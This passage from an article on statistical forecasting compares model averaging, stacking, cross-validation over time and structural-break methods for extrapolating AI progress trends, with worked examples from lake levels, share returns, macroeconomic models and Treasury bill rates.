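The shortcut came within one point of the exact one-year scores and within three points of the four-year scores. In the simulations, it needed a refit for at most 3% of the observations for both one-step and four-step forecasts. It works better when observations are added than when they are removed, because a posterior based on fewer data is wider and its draws cover the narrower posterior that replaces it. When Bürkner and colleagues started with the full record and removed observations, the quadratic needed refits for 9% of the observations instead of 2%.

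Growth curves for AI don't need the shortcut, but $k$ may still be useful as a warning. Vehtari (2020) notes in *Cross-validation FAQ* that very high values often point to a wrong model, an outlier or a mistake in the data. A jump in $k$ after a single AI release could be an early sign of a structural break, although one unusual release could also cause that jump.

Even exact scores can vary from one analysis to the next. A tutorial for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, repeats the Lake Huron analysis and gets exact scores of −92.3 for one-year forecasts and −405.5 for four-year forecasts. The four-year score is nearly six points from the published figure. Vehtari's rule of thumb is that two models whose scores differ by less than four points have very similar predictive performance. In Bayesian model averaging (BMA), a four-point difference in log marginal likelihood would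 give odds of 55 to 1.

### Expanding or rolling windows

Bürkner and colleagues used an expanding window, which keeps all earlier data in every fit. A rolling window drops the oldest observation each time it adds a new one. After a break in slope, an expanding-window fit keeps averaging the old and new growth rates, but a rolling-window fit reflects only the new rate once the window has passed the break.

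A rolling window makes the estimated trend less precise. For a straight line through evenly spaced points, the standard error of the slope is inversely proportional to the number of points to the power of 1.5, so halving the window makes the estimated growth rate about 2.8 times as uncertain. With a record of 15 AI models, an analyst using a rolling window of seven or eight would often mistake scatter for a change in trend. An analyst who can't choose between windows can stack two versions of the same curve, one fitted to a rolling window and the other to all earlier values. BMA doesn't allow this, since the marginal likelihood scores forecasts that use all earlier values.

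A rolling window changes only the data used for fitting, so the old folds still count in the total score. This matters for Kyoto because the trees have blossomed much earlier in recent years, possibly because of climate change. If this new regime covered, say, the last 50 years of the record, only 7% of the 727 forecasts would test how well a model predicts it.

### One step or several

Joint scores for blocks of years add little to one-year scores. For Kyoto, the 724 overlapping four-year blocks contain 2,896 values, with an average log score of −3.228 per value. The average for one-year forecasts is −3.227, almost the same, as the chain rule implies.

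For Lake Huron, the average drops from −1.20 to −1.37. The software predicted the later years of each block partly from its own predictions for the years in between, rather than from the observed levels. This is closer to what someone making a four-year forecast has to do. Bürkner and colleagues caution that such forecasts become highly uncertain if a level depends mainly on the previous year or two, and that it may be unwise to judge an autoregressive model on predictions so far ahead, at least with the shortcut.

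AI models also appear at irregular intervals, so four releases may span two months or a year. A forecaster who cares about 2028 should set the horizon in calendar time, by fitting each extrapolation to all models released before a cut-off date and then scoring its predictions for models released a year later.

### Folds that share the same later data

When each forecast covers four years and the cut-off moves forward one year at a time, almost every scored year falls in four folds, so one surprising year lowers four scores. The Lake Huron data have 75 such folds, but at most 19 of them can be chosen so that no two share a scored year.

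Overlap affects the two kinds of weights differently. Stacking maximises a sum over folds, and counting every fold four times multiplies that sum by four without changing which weights maximise it. But if an analyst replaces the marginal likelihood in the BMA formula with total LFO scores, counting each score four times raises the odds to the fourth power, so odds of 16 to 1 become 65,536 to 1. To avoid this, the analyst can divide the total by the number of times each value appears, or use only folds that do not overlap. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) uses folds that do not overlap. It cuts the end of each series into consecutive windows as long as the forecast horizon, and learns how to combine the models from their forecasts for each window.

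Overlap does not change the stacking weights, but it makes them look better supported than they are. For standard errors, Bürkner and colleagues suggest using every $M$th fold and treating those folds as independent. This probably still overstates the evidence, because Vehtari warns that dependence between folds tends to make standard errors too small, especially with short records and badly wrong models. He regards them as fairly reliable when the models have no serious errors, their scores differ by more than four points, and there are more than 100 observations, which few AI records have.

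### Evidence for and against time order

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared 11 ways of estimating forecast error on 62 real series, including river flows, electricity demand and share prices. They applied each method to the first 70% of a series, then compared its estimate with the model's actual error on the remaining 30%.

Half of the series were stationary, meaning that their average, variance and autocorrelation stayed the same over time. On these, ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles the observations, was competitive. On the 31 non-stationary series it was among the worst methods, and the best methods fit a model to one period and tested it on the next. Cerqueira and colleagues recommend doing this repeatedly, each time picking a date at random, fitting the model to a fixed-length window before it, and scoring the period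 just after it. This is close to LFO with a rolling window.

They also found that cross-validation tended to underestimate the true error, while methods that keep the data in time order tended to overestimate it, probably in part because the test models are fitted to less data than the final model. In LFO, this puts flexible curves at a disadvantage in the early folds.

AI trends are non-stationary, so these results favour LFO, but they aren't conclusive. Most of the series had between about 1,000 and 3,000 observations, and the forecasts were one step ahead and scored by the size of the error rather than by log score. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) also notes that studies of this sort test how well a method estimates a model's error, not whether it selects the best model.

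There is a real argument against using LFO for model selection. *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (Cooper, Simpson and colleagues, 2023) examines how often different schemes choose the worse of two models. It distinguishes between scoring held-out values one at a time and scoring them jointly. Suppose a model assigns a correlation of 0.9 to the lake levels of two consecutive years. Two years that are both one standard deviation above average fit this well, but a year one standard deviation above average followed by a year one standard deviation below does not. The two cases get the same score if each year is scored separately, but under joint scoring the second is about 13,000 times less probable.

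Cooper and colleagues simulated 500 datasets and divided each into ten parts for cross-validation. As autocorrelation increased, scoring observations one at a time led to the worse model being picked more often, while joint scoring was hardly affected. Vehtari concludes that cross-validation with jointly scored blocks is likely to select time-series models better than leave-future-out cross-validation (LFO), even when the purpose is to forecast. This method allows later data into the fit, which adds some bias, but its scores are less noisy than LFO's.

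But the simulated processes were stationary. If the growth rate changes partway through a record, data from after the change help a model predict the period before it, and a forecaster won't have such later data. For AI trends, this bias is probably a bigger problem than noise. Noise still matters, though, especially in a test that scores only the most distant value of each forecast, as a fair test of long horizons must.

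### A three-year AI record

Take a record that covers the 36 months to December 2026, and let the first 12 months be the minimum training period. If the analyst moves the cut-off forward a month at a time, the number of folds is:

| Forecast horizon | Overlapping folds | Folds with no shared months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22 | 8 |
| 6 months | 19 | 4 |
| 12 months | 13 | 2 |
| 24 months | 1 | 1 |

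The 13 one-year folds contain only two non-overlapping years of outcomes, and raising the training period to 18 months leaves only one. With two folds, stacking can do little more than identify which model did better. If two models are equally good and the folds are independent, there is a 50% chance that one model will do better on both folds, and stacking will then give it 100% of the weight. If the trend breaks between the two forecast years, there is only one fold for each regime.

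Shorter horizons give more folds, but the rival curves barely differ over them. Ten separate one-year folds would need 11 years of data. Even then, no fold can test a forecast that reaches further than the record. According to *When LOO and other cross-validation approaches are valid* (2018), extrapolation far beyond the observed data requires an explicit model of future conditions. For AI, that model would include the supply of chips, money and electricity.

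## The 2008 financial crisis: model weights during a real break

Daily data give an analyst thousands of forecasts to score, instead of the handful that a three-year AI record allows. Chance therefore affects the weights much less, and the difference between BMA and stacking is easier to see. Geweke and Amisano used daily S&P 500 returns from 1972 to 2005, which include the crash of October 1987 but end before the 2008 financial crisis.

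### Six models of share returns

Geweke and Amisano's six models differ mainly in how they treat volatility, the size of the daily swings. The simplest draws every return from one normal distribution. In GARCH models, a large swing raises volatility for the days that follow. EGARCH also lets rises and falls in price have different effects, and t-GARCH gives more probability to extreme days. In the stochastic volatility model, volatility follows a random path of its own, and the Markov mixture switches between hidden states. Geweke and Amisano fitted each model to the latest 1,250 trading days, forecast the next day's return, then moved forward a day and repeated the process. This gave 7,324 forecasts from December 1976 onwards.

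| Model | Total log score | Weight in the best fixed mixture | Points lost if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | −10,570.8 | 0% | 0 |
| GARCH | −9,574.4 | 0% | 0 |
| EGARCH | −9,549.4 | 32% | 19.5 |
| Stochastic volatility | −9,460.9 | 0% | 0 |
| Markov mixture | −9,336.6 | 26% | 31.3 |
| t-GARCH | −9,317.5 | 42% | 15.5 |

The t-GARCH model leads the Markov mixture by 19 points. If these scores were log marginal likelihoods, BMA would favour t-GARCH by about 200 million to one. They are not exactly that, because they leave out the first five years and come from rolling windows. The best fixed mixture scores −9,264.8, 53 points better than t-GARCH alone, and gives nearly a third of its weight to EGARCH, even though EGARCH trails t-GARCH by 232 points.

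A model's weight is also a poor guide to how much removing it would hurt the mixture. Of the three models with positive weight, t-GARCH has the most, yet removing it hurts the mixture least. The best single model can even get zero weight. Suppose one model gives two outcomes densities of 0.4 and 0.4, a second gives them 0.1 and 1.0, and a third gives them 1.0 and 0.1. The first has the highest total log score, −1.83 against −2.30 for each of the others. But an equal mixture of the second and third gives each outcome a density of 0.55, and adding any of the first model would lower both densities.

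The best fixed weights depend on the whole record, so nobody could have used them at the time. Geweke and Amisano therefore also recomputed the weights every day using only past forecasts. These weights kept changing, and late in the record weight was still shifting from t-GARCH to EGARCH, but their total score was only 3 points below that of the best fixed weights. Equal weights on the three surviving models scored 2 points higher than the recomputed weights, although nobody could have known in 1976 which three to keep.

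Fixed weights miss more of the possible gain from combining models when a process moves between regimes. In a simulated example from the same paper, each value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose mean is 1 if the previous value was positive and −1 if it was negative. One candidate model has a constant mean of 1 and the other a constant mean of −1. Each has a variance of 3 to allow for the times when its mean is wrong. Each candidate alone has an average log score of −1.97, and the best fixed mixture, half of each, scores −1.87. Giving all the weight to whichever candidate suits the current regime would score −1.63, so the fixed mixture captures about a third of the possible gain.

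### Two models of the US economy

*Dynamic prediction pools* (Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide, 2016) lets the weights on two models change over time and tests them on forecasts from 1992 to 2011, a period that includes the 2008 crisis. Both are dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive the path of an economy from random shocks and the decisions of households, firms and a central bank. Both forecast US output growth and inflation over the next four quarters. Only one model includes financial frictions, which make firms with weak balance sheets pay more to borrow, so that trouble in credit markets cuts investment.

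Let $\lambda_t$ be the weight on the model with frictions. The combined density is $\lambda_t$ times that model's density plus $1 - \lambda_t$ times the other's, as in stacking, but the weight follows a random path:

$$\lambda_t = \Phi(x_t), \qquad x_t = \rho\, x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is a standard normal shock, and $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. After each outcome, Bayes' rule moves the estimate of $\lambda_t$ towards the model that gave the outcome a higher density. The persistence $\rho$ controls how long that evidence affects the estimate. At $\rho = 1$ the weight never changes, so all past forecasts count equally. At $\rho = 0$ past forecasts provide no information about the next weight, and the best guess is always one half.

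Del Negro and colleagues found strong evidence that the weights changed. The model with frictions forecast better in periods of financial distress and worse in calm ones, and its weight rose and fell accordingly. The weights moved early enough for the combined forecasts to beat BMA, the best fixed weights and equal weights in real time. In a post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, they explained that they took this approach because models that work well in some periods may not work well in others.

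This is direct evidence that moving weights can help in a real break, but there is not much of it. Twenty years contain at most 20 non-overlapping four-quarter periods, and only one or two of them fall in the crisis. The four-quarter horizon also delays the response. A forecast made just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008 could not be scored until the autumn of 2009, so until then the weights were updated only on forecasts made before the collapse.

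Hindsight probably helped as well. Del Negro and colleagues computed the weights using only the data available at each date, but they chose the two models after the crisis, when it was clear that credit markets had mattered. A forecaster in 2007 might have left out the model with frictions, and then no weighting method could have given it any weight.

### Forgetting old scores

A simpler method does about as well. Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection in time series*, note that Del Negro and colleagues got comparable forecasts of inflation and output growth from dynamic model averaging, which changes BMA by a single number, the forgetting factor $\alpha$. After each outcome, the analyst multiplies every weight by the density that the model gave to the outcome, as in BMA. The analyst then raises the results to the power $\alpha$ and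 rescales them:

$$w_{t+1,k} = \frac{\left(w_{t,k}\; p_k(y_t)\right)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(w_{t,j}\; p_j(y_t)\right)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p_k(y_t)$ is short for the predictive density of model $k$. If $\alpha = 1$, this is BMA. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the weights become equal. In between, old scores fade. If two models start with equal weights, and $d_t$ is the difference between their log scores at time $t$, the log odds after $t$ forecasts are

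$$\log\frac{w_{t+1,A}}{w_{t+1,B}} = \alpha\, d_t + \alpha^2 d_{t-1} + \alpha^3 d_{t-2} + \cdots$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, a score from 11 periods before the latest counts 31% as much as the latest. With $\alpha = 0.7$, it counts 2% as much. In the earlier example of models A and B, the better model on each occasion gives the outcome a density of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.1. After a run of 60 forecasts that favour A, B can overtake A with seven in its own favour if $\alpha = 0.9$, whereas under BMA it needs 60 just to draw level.

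The drawback in a calm period is that the weights never settle. Suppose that A's log score is 0.05 higher on average, and that the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across forecasts. BMA would eventually put nearly all the weight on A. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the average log odds level off at 0.45, a weight of 61%, and chance keeps moving A's weight between about 36% and 81%. These swings do little harm when the two models forecast about equally well.

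Dynamic model averaging has little downside when one model is far ahead. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler developed the method in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging* to predict the output of a cold rolling mill, which presses metal into thinner sheets. The mill's sensors measure the output with a delay, so the forecasts had to cover the time before the measurements arrived. Raftery reports that the weights quickly converged on the best model when there were only a few physically based models and one was clearly the best.

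Raftery and colleagues also added a tiny constant to every weight so that no model's weight could drop to zero after a freak observation. Bernaciak and Griffin point out that this constant can matter a great deal. It keeps some probability on models that are currently doing badly, giving the combined forecast fatter tails. Fatter tails reduce the penalty for a missed forecast after a sudden switch, but they lower the average score if switches are rare.

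### Discounting on two levels

The right forgetting factor depends on how often the trend breaks, which the analyst rarely knows. Bernaciak and Griffin's answer, loss discounting, is to use several factors at once and weight them by their own recent results. Their main version has two layers. In the first, each factor $\alpha_m$ on a list produces its own weights for the $K$ models:

$$w_{t,k}^{(m)} \propto \exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\alpha_m^{\,i-1}\,\log p_k(y_{t-i})\right)$$

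Each set of weights gives a combined forecast with density $q_m(y_t)$. The second layer treats these combined forecasts as if they were models and weights them in the same way, using a final discount factor $\delta$:

$$v_{t,m} \propto \exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\delta^{\,i-1}\,\log q_m(y_{t-i})\right)$$

After a break, forecasts based on short memories score better, so the second layer moves weight to them. In calm periods it moves weight back towards forecasts based on long memories. The log score can be replaced with another measure, and in one test Bernaciak and Griffin used a currency portfolio's return divided by its risk.

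They first tried the method on 2,001 simulated values whose average level jumped abruptly between −1, 0 and 1. Each of 20 forecasters assumed a different constant level, so none was right throughout. The second test used monthly exchange rates for ten major currencies from 1989 to 2020, with a small pool of 32 models and a large one of 2,048. The average log scores were:

| Method | Simulation | Exchange rates, 32 models | Exchange rates, 2,048 models |
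|---|---|---|---|
| BMA | −4.34 | – | 21.91 |
| Equal weights | – | 21.71 | 20.82 |
| One forgetting factor, best setting | −0.49 | 22.11 | 22.22 |
| Two-layer discounting, best setting | −0.42 | 22.16 | 22.37 |

In the simulation, BMA's weight settled on one forecaster early and stayed there through every later jump. A single forgetting factor of 0.6 avoided most of the damage, but a factor of 0.95 scored only −0.70. Two-layer discounting was much less sensitive to its setting, scoring between −0.43 and −0.42 for every final discount from 0.95 down to 0.6. This is its main advantage, because an analyst with one break in the record can't tune a forgetting factor reliably. The table uses the best settings in hindsight, but choosing the final discount from the first ten years of exchange rates alone gave 22.15 for the small pool, almost the same as the best.

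The simulation also shows that a tiny floor on the weights can change the score substantially. A forgetting factor of 1 should reproduce BMA, yet Bernaciak and Griffin report a score of −0.80 for it, far above BMA's −4.34. The likely reason is that they added a constant to every weight, which at only $10^{-20}$ was still enough to let a discarded forecaster regain weight.

If no break comes, two-layer discounting may score worse than BMA, but a final discount of 1 limits the loss. The second layer is then ordinary BMA over the listed factors, and Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) note that such a mixture of $N$ forecasters never falls more than $\log N$ behind the best of them, however long the record. This is because the mixture's probability for the whole record is the average of $N$ probabilities, so it is at least $1/N$ of the largest. Bernaciak and Griffin's list had 12 factors,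 including 1, so the total score can't fall more than 2.5 points behind BMA's. Lower final discounts did better in their tests but do not have this guarantee.

The same result is a point in favour of BMA. Even if none of the six candidates is true, BMA always finishes within 1.8 points of the best one. But "best" here means the best single model over the whole record, which may be a poor standard if the record contains a break.

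Two-layer discounting also cannot move the weighted average of the central forecasts above the highest or below the lowest, whatever factors are chosen. In a third test, on quarterly US inflation, all four candidate models were at times wrong in the same direction, and a more elaborate method that can go outside their range did best. If a trend has sped up, reweighting therefore helps only if at least one candidate grows fast enough.

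### Moving a fixed share of the weight

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, approached the problem from machine learning. They asked how close a forecaster can get to someone who divides the record into segments with hindsight and uses the best model in each. Their fixed-share rule begins with the BMA update, which gives model $k$ an interim weight $u_{t,k}$. Every model then passes a fraction $s$ of its weight to the others, in equal parts:

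$$w_{t+1,k} = (1-s)\,u_{t,k} + \frac{s}{K-1}\left(1-u_{t,k}\right)$$

Suppose that A and B have interim weights of 98% and 2%, and $s$ is 5%. A passes 4.9 percentage points to B and receives 0.1, so the new weights are 93.2% and 6.8%. However badly B has done, its next weight is at least 5%, and a few good forecasts are enough to restore it. If the better model always gives the outcome four times as much density as the other, B takes the lead two forecasts after a break in B's favor, or three if $s$ is 1%.

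The rule is exactly BMA applied to sequences of models instead of single models, with a probability $s$ of switching at each step. Three models and 20 forecasts allow about 3.5 billion sequences, but, as IISc's *Lecture 10 Scribe Notes* (2015) explain, the analyst only has to keep one weight per model. This view also gives the cost. A sequence with $k$ switches over $T$ forecasts has prior probability

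$$\frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{s}{K-1}\right)^{k}(1-s)^{T-1-k}$$

and the fixed-share forecast can't fall behind that sequence by more than minus the logarithm of this number. In a calm period $k$ is zero, and apart from the initial $\log K$, the cost is at most $-\log(1-s)$ per forecast. That is about 0.05 points for $s$ = 5% and 0.01 for $s$ = 1%. Unlike the cost of BMA, it goes on rising for as long as the calm lasts.

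The best rate is about the number of breaks divided by the number of forecasts, but the analyst doesn't know this ratio in advance. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*, shows how to tune the rate automatically. Automatic tuning adds the same loss as estimating the probability that a biased coin lands heads, roughly 2 or 3 points over 100 forecasts. On a short AI record, that could cancel much of the gain. It may be better to choose a rate by judgement, based on how often such trends have broken before.

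### What a quick recovery costs

Models A and B make it possible to compare all these methods. Let A do better on each of the first ten forecasts. Then either A continues to do better for another ten, or there is a break and B does better on all of them. Every method starts with equal weights and updates after each outcome. The table gives the points that each one loses to a forecaster who always uses the better model:

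| Method | No break | Break after ten forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| BMA | 0.7 | 13.9 |
| Stacking | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| Equal weights | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.9 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Fixed share of 5% | 1.6 | 4.1 |

With a break, equal weights do better than both BMA and stacking, simply because they don't depend on evidence from before the break. Fixed share loses the least. It gives up about one point over 20 calm forecasts and saves almost ten if the break comes, so on these figures it is worth using whenever the chance of a break is above roughly 10%.

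In real forecasts, the worse model sometimes wins by luck. If A is the better model but B wins 40% of the time, B will win two consecutive forecasts 16% of the time. Under a fixed share of 5%, two wins are enough to raise B's weight from 7% to 56%. Methods that recover quickly from breaks also respond quickly to luck, because the two look the same when a break occurs.

When one-year forecasts do not overlap, even a recovery "two forecasts after a break" takes two years. All these rules also change only the weights, so they do not widen the candidates' own forecasts to allow for future breaks.

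### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Estimated weights often do worse than equal weights, although in theory they should do at least as well, since equal weights are one of the options. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues trace the evidence back to the M-competition, a contest between forecasting methods on 1,001 time series, in which a simple average beat the individual methods. In the later M4 competition, an equally weighted combination came third for yearly series, ahead of many complicated entries.

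The usual explanation is error in the estimated weights. For point forecasts, the weights with the smallest expected squared error depend on how large each model's errors are and how closely they are correlated. For two unbiased forecasts with error standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $r$, the best weight on A is

$$w_A = \frac{\sigma_B^2 - r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

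Forecasts of the same trend usually miss in the same direction, so suppose the correlation between their errors, $r$, is 0.9. The best weight on A is then 96% if B's errors are 10% larger than A's, and zero if they are 10% smaller. With only 15 past forecasts, the estimated ratio between the two error sizes has a standard error of about 11%, so chance alone can move the weight across almost its whole range. Equal weights would be safer, and when B's errors are 10% larger, they raise the typical error by only about 2% compared with the best weight.

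Stacking has the same problem. In the version of the example where A wins 60% of the time and its ideal weight is two thirds, equal weights lose 0.020 points per forecast compared with the ideal. A stacking weight estimated from ten independent forecasts loses 0.048 on average, because the estimate is so often far off. That loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of forecasts, so stacking needs about 25 to match equal weights. Each additional candidate adds another weight to estimate, which adds more error.

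Equal weights did well in Geweke and Amisano's test because the best weights, 42%, 32% and 26%, were close to a third each, and the score hardly changes with the weights near the best mixture. Estimation error was not the reason, since it was small with 7,324 forecasts. In Bernaciak and Griffin's inflation test, BMA, equal weights, a single forgetting factor and two-layer discounting, at their best settings, finished within one point of each other over 100 quarters. The more flexible methods sometimes put too much weight on one model just before it did badly.

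Equal weights do poorly when the list contains many poor models. In the exchange-rate test with 2,048 models, they scored 1.1 points a month below BMA and 1.5 below two-layer discounting. Wang and colleagues stress that a simple average works best when the forecasts are accurate and differ from one another. As a compromise, Bernaciak and Griffin averaged only the few models with the best recent scores. On inflation, an equal average of the best two beat BMA and both forgetting methods, though only by a point or two in total. In the simulation with abrupt jumps, averages of the best three or four scored −0.52, close to the score of the best single forgetting factor.

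## US Treasury bill rates: allowing for breaks that have not happened yet

The methods in the last case move weight between models after a break has affected their scores. A forecast several years ahead also has to allow for breaks that may happen before its target date. Past scores cannot rank models by how well they handle a kind of break that no fold contains.

Suppose model A assumes the current trend will continue. Model B makes the same forecast but allows a 5% chance each period of a break away from the trend. While no break comes, B gives each outcome about 95% of the density that A does. After 20 periods without a break, BMA with equal prior probabilities gives B a weight of 26%. Stacking gives B no weight, because B scored slightly worse on every fold. Twenty calm periods are evidence that breaks are fairly rare, but giving B no weight means forecasting as if they never happen.

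In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (2004), a working paper whose article version was published in 2006, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann used past breaks to estimate how often new ones occur and how large they are, and included both estimates in the forecast. They tested this method on the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government.

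### The chance of a break before the forecast date

The simplest version needs only the probability $h$ of a break in any one period. The chance of no break over $n$ periods is then

$$(1-h)^n$$

If $h$ is 10% a year, this is 90% for one year, 59% for five and 35% for ten.

Without a break, the current trend continues. After a break, the series follows a new slope that nobody knows yet, so the forecaster needs a distribution of possible slopes. If at most one break can happen, the forecast is the mixture

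$$p(y_{T+n}) = (1-h)^n\, p(y_{T+n} \mid \text{no break}) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} h(1-h)^{j-1}\, p(y_{T+n} \mid \text{break in period } j)$$

where $T$ is the date of the last observation.

As an example, take a quantity that doubles once a year, with $h$ at 10% a year. Let the new slopes have a normal distribution centred on one doubling a year, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If there is no break, the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. A five-year forecast then has these parts:

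| Break at the start of | Probability | Years on the new slope | Standard deviation, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 59% | 0 | 0.3 |
| Year 5 | 7% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Year 4 | 7% | 2 | 1.0 |
| Year 3 | 8% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Year 2 | 9% | 4 | 2.0 |
| Year 1 | 10% | 5 | 2.5 |

The central forecast is still five doublings, or 32-fold growth, but the chance of missing by more than one doubling in either direction rises from 0.1% to about 20%. For a one-year forecast, that chance rises only from 0.1% to 1%, so we can learn little about whether the allowance for breaks is right from short forecasts, which are the easiest to test. If the new slopes were centred on some other growth rate, the central forecast would also move towards that rate at longer horizons.

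### Learning from past regimes

The full model estimates both the break probability and the distribution of new parameters:

1. Each month, the interest rate either stays in its current regime or moves to a new one. It never returns to an old regime.
2. Within regime $j$, the rate follows $y_t = \beta_{j,0} + \beta_{j,1}\, y_{t-1} + \sigma_j \varepsilon_t$. The coefficient $\beta_{j,1}$ measures how persistent the rate is from month to month, and $\sigma_j$ is the typical size of a monthly shock. A break changes all three parameters.
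3. The coefficients of all regimes come from one shared normal distribution, and the shock sizes come from another shared distribution. The data update the centres and spreads of both.
4. Each regime has its own monthly probability of continuing, which also comes from a shared distribution.
5. To forecast, the analyst simulates many possible futures. Whenever a regime ends in a simulation, the next one gets parameters drawn from the shared distributions.

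The shared distributions make a forecast possible after a new break. *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011) explains that if the regimes had nothing in common, the forecast would rely on the prior alone. A vague prior could then produce extreme forecasts.

Pesaran and colleagues fitted the model to monthly rates from July 1947 to December 1997, from a data set that ran to December 2002. They used marginal likelihood to compare versions with zero to seven past breaks. With equal prior probabilities for one to seven breaks, the version with six breaks had a probability of 82% and the version with seven had 18%. The odds against a version with no breaks were about $10^{76}$ to one. The six breaks came in 1957, 1960, 1966, 1979, 1982 and 1989. A typical monthly shock was 0.13 percentage points in the early 1960s and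 1.6 points between October 1979 and October 1982.

BMA therefore clearly favours one number of past breaks, but it can't show whether to allow for future ones. The model has the same marginal likelihood whether it allows new breaks after 1997 or rules them out, because the two versions are identical up to that date.

For a regime that has just begun, the estimated chance of a break averages 2.8% a month. The regime in place at the end of 1997 had already lasted more than eight years, and applying the model's updating rule to that record lowers the estimate to about 1.4%. At a constant 1.4%, the chance of another five years without a break would be 43%. Allowing for uncertainty about $h$ raises this to about 49%, because lower values of $h$ make a long period without a break much more likely.

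### Five years of forecasts from a single date

Pesaran and colleagues forecast the rate for each of the next 60 months, using only data up to December 1997. Their rivals included the same model without new breaks and three ordinary regressions. One regression used the full record, another used the latest five years, and the third gave older data less weight. The typical errors (root mean squared errors over all 60 months) were:

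| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Regimes, new breaks allowed | 1.37 |
| Regimes, no new breaks | 1.58 |
| Regression, latest five years | 2.00 |
| Regression, older data discounted | 2.04 |
| Regression, full record | 2.06 |

Allowing for new breaks reduced the typical error by 13%. Pesaran and colleagues also counted the months in which the actual rate fell outside the central 90% of the forecast distribution. A well-calibrated forecast would miss in about one month in ten. Their percentages imply these counts:

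| Months ahead | New breaks allowed | No new breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 36 (1998–2000) | 11 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| 37 to 60 (2001–2002) | 0 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

Interest rates fell sharply after 2000, and a separate fit to 1998–2002 suggested that a new regime had begun. The version that did not allow for new breaks kept forecasting rates that were too high. Before the fall, however, it had been the better calibrated of the two, so an analyst who compared their forecast errors at the end of 2000 would have chosen it.

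All 60 forecasts start from the same month, so the effect of a long horizon cannot be separated from the effect of the years 2001 and 2002. The forecasts are in effect one fold containing one break. Xu and Perron (2018), in *Forecasting in the presence of in and out of sample breaks*, used the same series but made forecasts throughout 1968–2002. Their model has coefficients that shift at random times and tend to return to their past average. It reduced the mean squared error by 3% to 8% compared with a regression on all earlier data, with larger gains at longer horizons. The corresponding reduction in the 1997 test is 56%. Xu and Perron's model also beat the earlier one in most comparisons of forecasts made every 12 months. The gain from allowing for breaks is therefore probably much smaller on average than the 1997 test suggests.

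Bauwens and colleagues compared forecasting methods more broadly, on 60 quarterly and monthly economic series from 1959 to 2011. No method was best for every series. Models with breaks tended to have smaller point errors, but models without breaks often did better when the score used the whole predictive density. Simple rolling-window forecasts also often did well.

### How much old data to keep

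A forecast that allows for new breaks still needs an estimate of the current slope. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that using only data from after a recent break is not always the best way to estimate it. Older data bias the estimate towards the old slope, but they also make it less noisy.

Their result is simplest for an average growth rate. Suppose there are $v$ changes from the new regime, and the analyst adds the latest $m$ changes from the old one. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two growth rates, divided by the standard deviation of a single change. As a multiple of the variance of a single change, the expected squared error of the estimate is

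$$\left(\frac{m}{m+v}\right)^2 \delta^2 + \frac{1}{m+v}$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The best share of old data in the window is $1/(2v\delta^2)$, or all available old data if that share is out of reach. With eight quarters since the break and 24 before it, the squared error is:

| Size of the break ($\delta$) | New data only | With 3 old quarters | With all 24 old quarters |
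|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.096 | 0.066 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.110 | 0.172 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.165 | 0.594 |

It is best to keep all the data if the break is small and drop the data from before the break if it is large. For a medium-sized break, keeping a few quarters from before it helps slightly. Older data are also more useful when the series was less noisy before the break.

In practice, the analyst has to estimate both the date and the size of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated 5,000 records for each of several kinds of break, using regressions in which one variable helps to predict another. With 100 observations and a break after the 75th, the mean squared errors of the forecasts, relative to those from the full record, were:

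| Method | No break | Small break | Large break |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only, break date known | – | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| New data only, break date estimated | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Equal average over many windows | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The equal average fits the same model to windows with different starting dates and needs no estimate of the break date. It does better when the break is small and hard to date. A large break is easy to find, so averaging in windows full of old data only makes the forecast worse. Using the estimated break to calculate the best share of old data generally did slightly worse than dropping the old data, because the estimates were so imprecise.

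Pesaran and Timmermann also tried choosing the window by its forecast errors over the last quarter of the record, which is close to LFO. They suggest a window should contain at least two or three times as many observations as the model has parameters. All of these methods assume no further break before the forecast date, so they improve the first part of the mixture, but the forecaster must still determine $h$ and the distribution of new slopes.

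### What one or two breaks can teach

The Treasury bill record contains six breaks, but many AI records contain only one or two. One objection is that the prior would then almost entirely determine $h$ and the size of the next break. Xu and Perron say that good forecasts of breaks need information from past breaks, although a tight prior can partly make up for a lack of it.

For $h$, the objection is only partly right. Suppose that a quarterly record covers six years and contains one break. A beta prior on $h$, the kind that Pesaran and colleagues used, has the same effect as adding some imaginary earlier quarters to the record:

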